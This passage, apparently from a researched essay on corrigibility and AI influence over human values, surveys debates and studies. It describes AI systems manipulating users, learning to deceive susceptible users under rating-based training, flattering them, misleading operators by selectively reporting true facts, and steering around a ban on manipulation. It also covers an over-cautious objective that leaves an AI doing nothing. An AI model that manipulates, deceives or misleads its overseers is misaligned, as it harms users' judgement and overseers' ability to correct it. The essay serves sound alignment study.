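Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, replied that Christiano's corrigibility is about the AI's motives as well as its results. He said the valet is not corrigible if he steers the billionaire towards judging charities by administrative costs because that makes them easier for the valet to compare. Doing so because the billionaire has always been frugal is fine, though it would be better to describe the different ways of persuading him and ask which he would endorse. I think this answers the concern about a selfish valet but leaves much of the charity case unanswered. A valet with no ulterior motive still has to choose which approach to present first, and a man with vague ideas may endorse whichever one he hears first.

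Christiano suggested a test. Suppose an AI holds a conversation in order to make him value X without his knowing. He would object to this if asked beforehand, however pleasant the conversation was. So he asks the AI what it is trying to achieve. If it answers that it wants him to believe X, he tells it that it has misunderstood what he wants, and it changes its behaviour. If it gives a misleading answer, he asks related questions until he notices an inconsistency. To avoid detection, the AI would have to construct an elaborate set of lies, which is a much more blatant failure than a slanted conversation. He hoped that this would leave no unclear cases between an AI that behaves corrigibly and one that works hard to deceive him.

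Armstrong considered this a better account of corrigibility than any earlier one, but thought it gave little help when the AI has to work out the person's preferences, as with the charities. True answers can also mislead. A scheming valet could truthfully say that he was doing his best to help the billionaire write his will.

Dai described an adviser that passes the test without scheming. It tells the user that, on its best understanding of moral philosophy, they probably ought to value X, and it offers to set out the most important arguments on both sides. It is truthful about itself, but it gives some kinds of argument too much weight, and its effort to make its arguments easy to understand also makes them very convincing. The user asks many questions, gets honest answers, notices nothing wrong and comes away wrongly believing that they should value X. Christiano's questions can expose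 a hidden purpose, but this adviser has none. It is bad at moral philosophy, and the user would notice only if they were better at it.

### The original user or the current one

After that conversation, should the AI defer to the user as they were before hearing of X, or as they are now that they believe in it? This is the same question Armstrong raised about the billionaire, and the answer matters a great deal for Christiano's claim that corrigibility has a basin of attraction.

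Put a user's values on a line, in an invented example, with the original values at 0. Each conversation with a slightly biased adviser moves them 0.02 in the same direction. The user hardly notices any single step, but after 50 conversations they are at 1.0. Now add something that pulls the user back, by removing a tenth of the accumulated distance before each new step. If dₙ is the distance after n conversations, then

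dₙ₊₁ = 0.9 dₙ + 0.02, which gives dₙ = 0.2 (1 − 0.9ⁿ).

The distance is 0.13 after 10 conversations and 0.199 after 50. It never reaches 0.2, because at that distance the pull would exactly cancel the next step. The adviser is as biased as before, but its errors no longer add up without limit.

An AI that defers to the current user provides no such pull. It measures its mistakes from wherever the user stands now, so after every conversation it measures a distance of zero, and a tenth of that is still zero. Christiano's basin does shrink the gap between the user and the AI's picture of the user. If that gap halved with every conversation, it would be less than a thousandth of the original after ten. By then the AI would understand the user almost perfectly, but the user would still be moving 0.02 at a time. Dai described the basin as a moving target that the AI itself can push around.

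Deferring to the original user doesn't solve this either. As Dai pointed out, once the AI has persuaded the user of something wrong, nothing pushes the AI back towards the earlier belief. The user no longer holds that belief, so they can't correct the AI. Designers would need a standard that the conversations can't change, such as a reliable record of the user's earlier values or a model of what the user would conclude under ideal conditions.

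A pull towards old values can also undo good changes. If the user moves 0.5 because they have learned something true and important, the same rule shrinks that change to 0.17 after ten more conversations. An AI that had kept pulling people towards what they valued in 1600 would have pulled them towards accepting slavery.

Christiano chose the current user without hesitation, because he saw no other way to have a basin of attraction. He accepted that the AI would influence the user's values, as would the user and everything else in the world. He wanted the AI to influence them in the way the user wants, so that people end up no worse off than if they had reflected normally. People who must answer a moral question quickly may get it wrong with or without an AI, and he was not hoping for an AI that rules out moral error. A corrigible AI could understand this and be careful about irreversible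 commitments and value drift, as a thoughtful person would be.

Dai worried that small mistakes about how users want their values to change could snowball, as they do in the example. Dai also worried that many users have no clear idea of how they want their values to change, so the outcome would depend mostly on what the AI tends to do. Dai doubted that people could safely be cautious about values while every other field advanced quickly, and rejected the suggestion that this was asking for perfection, saying it would be enough for an AI to be as good at philosophy as it is at science and persuasion.

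Christiano asked whether AI was worse in this respect than other technology. Dai answered that once superintelligent AIs exist, most or all dealings between people will probably pass through them, which will affect people more than any other change in communications technology. Christiano replied that changes in how society is organised might still matter more. He found it plausible that new kinds of work, compulsory schooling, weaker family ties and the decline of religion had shifted people's values over the last few centuries more than AI will, and in ways nobody had endorsed. He saw no reason in principle to expect those shifts to be good and the ones from AI to be bad.

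The comparison with history is reassuring only if the influences on people remain varied. If each step of 0.02 went in a random direction, the user would typically be about 0.14 from the start after 50 conversations, and would need about 2,500 to reach 1.0. Schools, churches, employers and relatives have often pulled people in different directions, but one AI that talks to everybody with the same slight bias would push them all the same way. Armstrong hoped that some modest safeguards could at best turn an AI's influence into this kind of random walk, which would slow the drift considerably without stopping it.

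Christiano and Dai eventually agreed that protecting people from value drift and helping them with moral questions are separate problems from making an AI corrigible, and are worth listing explicitly. They still disagreed about how much these problems matter, and Christiano gave them a significantly lower priority.

### Can philosophy wait?

If corrigibility leaves these problems unsolved, people might still solve them later with the AI's help. *Corrigibility scales to value alignment* defends this plan by arguing that every approach to alignment must at some point translate values into behaviour, and that a corrigible AI lets people do so later, with better AI assistance. The essay doesn't claim that the outcome will be good, but it finds no stage at which switching from corrigibility to another approach would reduce the risk of catastrophe.

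Shah made a similar case in the discussion under *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (Dai, 2019). If metaphilosophy is worth solving, the operators and their corrigible AI can try to solve it together, which should be easier than solving it now. Dai replied that AI will probably speed up technology more than philosophy. Engineers can test ideas by experiment, so it is hard for an AI to lead them far astray, but philosophers have no such check. Companies will also spend more on technical ability because more customers want it. Delaying the switch to a better design is also risky, because any damage to people's values in the meantime will probably never be undone.

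Shah thought the gap might even narrow. Developers may produce AI in roughly the way evolution produced humans, which could give it a similar mix of abilities, and it would have plenty of philosophical writing to learn from. Humans are barely capable of philosophy, so there may be more room for improvement there than in engineering. Shah also suggested that over the last few centuries philosophical progress had improved the world faster than technology had corrupted people's values, but admitted that people with corrupted values would think so too. Dai granted that AI might become good at philosophy for the same unknown reasons humans did, but thought it risky to rely on this. Without a theory of what good philosophy is, people couldn't tell whether an AI was helping or misleading them.

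Waiting also leaves open who will do the correcting. One reader who favoured corrigibility saw this as its only major weakness, because the public might press for wrong answers even if philosophers found the right ones. The reader proposed raising everybody's standard of living, using a validated test to search the world for philosophical talent, and letting those selected work in isolation from public pressure. To keep them honest, the reader suggested forming 20 groups, later picking one at random, and acting on its conclusions only after 30 years. Another reader foresaw corruption and bad publicity, and objected that somebody would then have to align whatever body controls the corrigible AI.

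Dai later doubted that an AI could be both fully obedient and good at philosophy. In *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence*, Dai argues that nobody yet knows what values are, so a competent thinker should be uncertain about what they are. If there is an objective morality, an AI should perhaps follow that instead of its operators. An AI that takes this possibility seriously can't be sure it should serve them, and one that is wiser than they are will often have to accept corrections it has good reason to think mistaken. Training an AI to be certain that it should serve its operators could therefore damage its reasoning or teach it to hide its doubts.

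One commenter was less troubled, and thought an AI that hesitated over an order because it was morally uncertain would be a "huge win", provided it didn't then ruin everything. The commenter also saw no conflict if the AI values a certain relationship with its operators as an end in itself, because a more capable AI would then be better at maintaining that relationship. Such an AI could presumably tell its operators that it doubted their ethics and still let them decide, but they would have to recognise when its doubts were right.

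The plan also depends on time. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai writes that defending people against AI persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy, which could take at least several decades, judging by how slowly comparable fields have progressed. Dai thinks this may be impossible without a long pause in AI development, and worries that a movement to solve such problems will be overconfident unless it admits this early. A commenter under *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* feared that people would discover their AIs were poor philosophers too late to stop. The commenter saw one narrow way to avoid this: the AIs might themselves realise that they are bad at philosophy and understand why that makes it dangerous to continue. The commenter expected them to lack that insight too by default, but thought it might be somewhat easier to give them than philosophical skill.

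## Can influence on values be modelled, measured and prevented?

Zhu and his critics argued about hypothetical operators. Other researchers have since mathematically modelled an AI that changes the values it serves, and have looked for signs of such influence in experiments and in ordinary chatbot conversations.

### An AI that can change its own score

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) starts from the Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts step by step in an uncertain world. Normally, one fixed reward function scores everything the agent does. Carroll and colleagues let the person's values change along with the world. If the world is in state s and the person has values θ, the person scores the AI's action a as R_θ(s, a). The transition probabilities T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) cover both the new state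 of the world, s′, and the person's new values, θ′. An action that scores low now can therefore lead to higher scores later by changing the person's values.

Take an invented operator who campaigns for wild animals and is in one of two states, concerned or content. Each week the AI can help with the campaign, do nothing, or soothe the operator with exercises in acceptance. A single week of soothing makes the operator content for good. The concerned operator scores help at 6, nothing at 5 and soothing at 1. The content operator finds the campaign tiresome and scores help at 3, nothing at 5 and soothing at 10. Over three weeks, starting from concern, the totals are:

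| Who does the scoring | Help every week | Do nothing | Soothe every week |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator as they were at the start | 18 | 15 | 3 |
| The operator as they are each week | 18 | 15 | 21 |
| The operator as they are at the end | 18 | 15 | 30 |

The earlier self wants help, but the later self is delighted with the soothing. A company that adds up its users' ratings over a whole subscription is using the rule in the middle row, and it would train its AI to soothe. Over only two weeks, the same rule gives help a score of 12 and soothing 11, because the gain from soothing no longer makes up for the bad first week. Carroll and colleagues likewise found that a short planning horizon removes some, but not all, of the incentive to change people. Christiano's approval-directed agent would also keep helping.

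The model cannot distinguish soothing the operator from giving reading lessons to a child who would rather play. The numbers can be identical in both cases, but most people would side with the later self in the child's case, so they would reject a rule that the earlier self should always do the scoring.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives, including the three in the table. Each one either left the AI with a reason to influence people in ways they might not want, or made it too cautious. The most careful objective allows a plan only if every self the person might become prefers it to inaction. In the example, the concerned self rejects any plan that includes soothing and the content self rejects any plan that offers help without it, so the AI does nothing for three weeks.

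A commenter under *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* described another approach and attributed it, with low confidence in the details, to the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Christiano founded. The AI considers the person's future selves that would result from each possible action, gives them all honest information, and acts only if they approve on the whole. This handles an advertisement so persuasive that anyone who sees it wants a universe full of paperclips. The selves who never saw the advertisement learn what it leads to, hate that outcome, and outvote the self who saw it.

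The vote is less decisive when there are few options. If the content self has a share w of the vote, helping scores 6 − 3w per week, doing nothing scores 5 and soothing scores 1 + 9w. Helping wins while w is below a third, and soothing wins once w exceeds four ninths. Two of the three actions leave the operator concerned, so giving each action an equal vote makes w a third, where helping and doing nothing tie. If the designer removes "do nothing", w rises to a half and the AI soothes. The commenter acknowledged that the method needs a sensible way to weight the actions, and expected it to give garbage with extremely intelligent systems unless people had already handed the judging to an aligned AI.

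Another commenter would look at how the change happens, and borrowed a test from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. People normally defer to their own future opinions:

P_now(A | P_later(A) = x) = x.

Someone who learns that they will later believe A with probability x should already believe it with probability x, except when their later self is drunk or has been gaslit. The commenter calls a change legitimate when the person would defer to their later self in this way. Most people refuse heroin on similar grounds, although they know they would enjoy it and want more. The commenter suggests training a fast AI to predict where a slow, trusted process of deliberation would lead. The test doesn't specify what makes a process trustworthy, and the commenter expects the answer to be as complicated as human values.

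### What researchers have measured

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the incentive directly in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They had chat models talk to users simulated by another language model, then trained the chat models to produce more of the replies those users rated highly. In settings that resembled ordinary uses, such as booking travel and talking about personal problems, the models reliably learned to deceive and manipulate. When only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else, so a check on average behaviour would probably have missed the problem. Extra safety training and a second model that filtered out bad replies helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes by making the manipulation subtler.

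This supports the claim about yes-men that Zhu withdrew, at least for an AI that learns from ratings people give after it has acted. Christiano's agent follows a rating given beforehand by someone who understands the action, so the result doesn't refute him. But a company can collect millions of ratings after the fact, and nobody has as many careful judgements made in advance. The simulated users were easier to study than real people and perhaps easier to fool, and the experiment doesn't show how a superintelligence trained in some other way would behave.

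*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models can change people's political opinions through conversation. The experiment had 76,977 participants and covered 19 models and 707 issues. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its effect by as much as 51%, and changing its instructions raised it by as much as 27%. Tailoring the arguments to the individual mattered less. The most persuasive models mainly gave more information, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

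A person on guard against flattery and emotional pressure might not notice being influenced by a large number of facts, because that looks more like education than manipulation. But these were short conversations about political issues, and a shift of some points on an opinion scale is a much smaller change than agreeing to spend eternity on a lotus throne. No one knows whether the effect would level off or keep growing if a far more capable AI talked to the same person for years.

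*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) examines how flattery affects users' judgment and their approval of the AI. Across 11 models, AI endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than humans did. In two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict in their own lives, those who talked to a flattering AI were more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. Although the flattery made them worse at judging their own conduct, they rated the flattering replies as better, trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again.

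Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for similar patterns outside the laboratory. In *Who's in Charge?* they used automated classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for ones that might lead users to form false beliefs, adopt value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. Severe potential for false beliefs appeared in about one conversation in 1,300, for such value judgements in about one in 2,100, and for actions against the user's values in about one in 6,000. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships and other personal matters, and they rose over the period studied.

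Users rated these conversations higher than average. The ratings fell below average when there were signs that the user had adopted Claude's value judgement or acted against their own values. Some users had sent Claude's words to a partner or relative and came back to say they regretted it. But users who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated the conversations favourably.

That last group comes closest to the people in Zhu's story, who never regret anything. Designers can use regret as a warning only while some of the person's earlier judgement remains. The classifiers were mostly detecting potential for harm, since a transcript rarely shows what somebody did afterwards. It's also impossible to tell from the data which people the AI misled and which arrived already convinced. One or two bad conversations don't amount to value drift across a civilisation, either. The study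 does show that high approval isn't reliable evidence that an AI is leaving people's judgement intact.

### Making corrigibility the only goal

*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes an AI whose one overriding objective is to empower its operators to understand, correct and control it. Max Harms, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks designers go wrong when they give an AI anything else to care about. An AI that also wants to cure cancer has a reason to resist anyone who would stop it. The proposed AI would cure cancer only because its operators had asked, and would stop when they told it to. If they wanted it to be polite and harmless with customers, they would tell it to be.

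In one of the proposed training examples, the operator orders a pamphlet denying the Holocaust, and the AI refuses and supplies accurate history instead. Potham and Harms label the refusal a failure because the AI is pursuing something other than its operator's control. They replace "corrigible" with an invented word, "anapartistic", because language models already associate the usual term with ethical reasoning and with balancing the interests of several groups. One of their planned tests checks for gradual manipulation of the operator. Harms told Rob Wiblin, in an interview recorded for the 80,000 Hours podcast in October 2025, that essentially no empirical work had followed, and called the whole strategy "extremely dangerous", though still the least bad option if companies will not slow down.

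Harms had also tried to define the operator's power mathematically. In his example, Queen Alice values broccoli at −50, cake at 10 and pizza at 80. To find her power, Harms imagines somebody with other, randomly chosen tastes in her place and scores two cases by Alice's values. In the first, this person mistakenly gives Alice's order, and in the second, they give an order that suits their own tastes. Alice's power is the first score minus the second.

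Suppose Alice orders her favourite food 90% of the time and her servants bring what she ordered 70% of the time. The first case is worth 44.5 on average and the second 13.3, so her power is about 31. If the servants never made mistakes, it would be about 57. Now suppose the servants ignore her orders, read her body language and always bring her favourite dish. Both cases then give the same result, so her power is zero. The definition captures an important feature of Zhu's messiah, whose followers get everything they want without deciding anything.

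The measure of Alice's power needs an extra term for manipulation, because an AI might increase her power by giving her new values that are easier to act on. Harms's stopgap, which Byrnes criticised, multiplies the gain in power by a number between 0 and 1 that falls as her values move away from what they would be if the AI did nothing. One reader pointed out that this would stop the AI from protecting her against other manipulators. If an advertiser would have changed her mind in the AI's absence, then defending her moves her away from the baseline. Harms agreed, and added that in the extreme the AI might manipulate her on the advertiser's behalf. He suggested making the comparison one moment at a time, which would allow the AI to defend her, but a baseline that resets each time would hardly register a slow drift in her values.

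In 2025 Harms found a worse mistake in his formula. People's orders nearly always match their own values, but only the second case covers that situation, and the formula subtracts that case's score. A sufficiently powerful AI could therefore get the highest total by obeying orders given by mistake and making the world as horrible as possible whenever an order was sincere. Harms advised readers to discard the formula except as a cautionary tale.

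Harms still prefers corrigibility to any other target, partly because a near miss seems easier to recover from, but has become more doubtful about Christiano's basin of attraction. A small change to a mind can make a large difference to its corrigibility, and the last improvement might require a different kind of system. Testing may not reveal this in time. A mechanic can check a repair by driving the car, but the first real test of a superintelligence could be irreversible.

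### Anthropic's mixture

Anthropic chose a different design for Claude. The constitution it published in January 2026 describes the character and priorities it wants Claude to have. Claude is meant to both support human oversight and hold broader ethical values, with oversight taking higher priority. Claude may refuse to take part in something it finds wrong, as a conscientious objector would, but it should not lie, sabotage work or try to escape to get its way.

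Anthropic considered training an AI to care only about conforming to some outside authority. The approach appealed to it because an AI without values of its own has less reason to undermine its overseers. Anthropic decided against this partly because such an AI would have no ethics to guide it if it ever stopped conforming. It also worried that training for obedience and indifference might affect other parts of the AI's character.

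Anthropic asks Claude to persuade people only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound argument, and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. If Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it is influencing them, something has probably gone wrong. Anthropic also considers it acceptable for people to rely on Claude only if they would endorse that reliance on reflection. The AI in Zhu's story would easily pass the test of openness because it hides nothing, but it would fail the test of reliance, since it admits that the people on the thrones would have helped the animals if they had thought about it.

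An AI with ethical values might also have mentioned the animals before anyone sat down. Harms objects that those values give it something to protect, and that its other goals may eventually erode its corrigibility. A commenter under *Corrigibility scales to value alignment* saw more danger in pure corrigibility, because such an AI is never wiser or more moral than whoever controls it, and several of them could fight on their owners' behalf with superhuman skill. The commenter wanted a superintelligence to learn human values instead, and described Claude's constitution as a compromise between two approaches that Anthropic considers dangerous. Both dangers are real, but neither Harms nor the commenter has evidence from systems powerful enough to show which is worse.

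Byrnes doubts that a rule against manipulation would restrain an AI for long. People who become very good at changing others' minds generally use the skill fully and call it inspiration or charismatic leadership. An AI with strong preferences about the future might do the same.

### Can the operator simply forbid it?

In a 2026 exchange, one commenter proposed a simple remedy, "you tell it not to do that." On this view, a corrigible superintelligence will obey an operator who tells it not to use its powers of persuasion on them. In the discussion of Byrnes's essay, another commenter gave a more detailed version, in which the operator tells the AI not to do anything the operator would consider manipulative, and to report borderline cases. An AI that favours pink ponies, for example, would have to admit that it keeps describing futures in a way that makes ponies sound wonderful, and the operator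 could then tell it to stop.

The reply was that an AI that really wanted ponies could steer the operator away from asking the question, or arrange for someone less suspicious to ask it. It could also choose its methods in advance so that an honest description of them would sound harmless.

An AI can mislead an operator without saying anything false, by choosing which facts to report. Suppose there are 20 facts about a proposal, ten for and ten against, and each doubles the odds in its own direction, so that together they cancel out. If the AI reports five of the favourable facts and the operator takes them for a fair sample, the operator's odds go from even to 32 to 1, a probability of about 97%. Instructing the AI to tell the truth doesn't prevent this, but instructing it to report how it chose the facts would, provided it recognises that the choice matters and the operator pays attention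 to the answer.

The critic pictured the ban on manipulation as a detector inside the AI, with the rest of the AI searching for influence that the detector doesn't catch. The defender answered that this objection assumes a divided AI. An AI that truly wants to follow the instruction, the defender argued, would use all its intelligence to notice when it is manipulating someone, so it could get round the ban only by fooling itself. The defender is right about an AI with no competing wish, though such an AI could still mislead its operator through bad judgement, as Dai's honest but unphilosophical adviser does. If the AI has a competing wish, the ban is only as good as the operator's idea of what counts as manipulation.

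A third commenter suggested permitting influence only within narrow limits. The AI could help people understand the question they had asked, without considering what their new beliefs would lead them to do later. If it predicted that they might make a mistake, it would leave a note explaining its concern instead of quietly framing its answer to prevent the mistake. In the earlier example, this restriction works like a short planning horizon and has a similar drawback, because an AI that considers only the present question will miss some problems that develop slowly.

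The pink ponies stand for a more ordinary goal, positive feedback. The critic was really concerned about an AI that had learned to want it during training, which is very close to what Williams and colleagues produced with their simulated users. If an operator tells such an AI not to manipulate anyone, the AI has one more instruction to follow in a way that earns a good rating.
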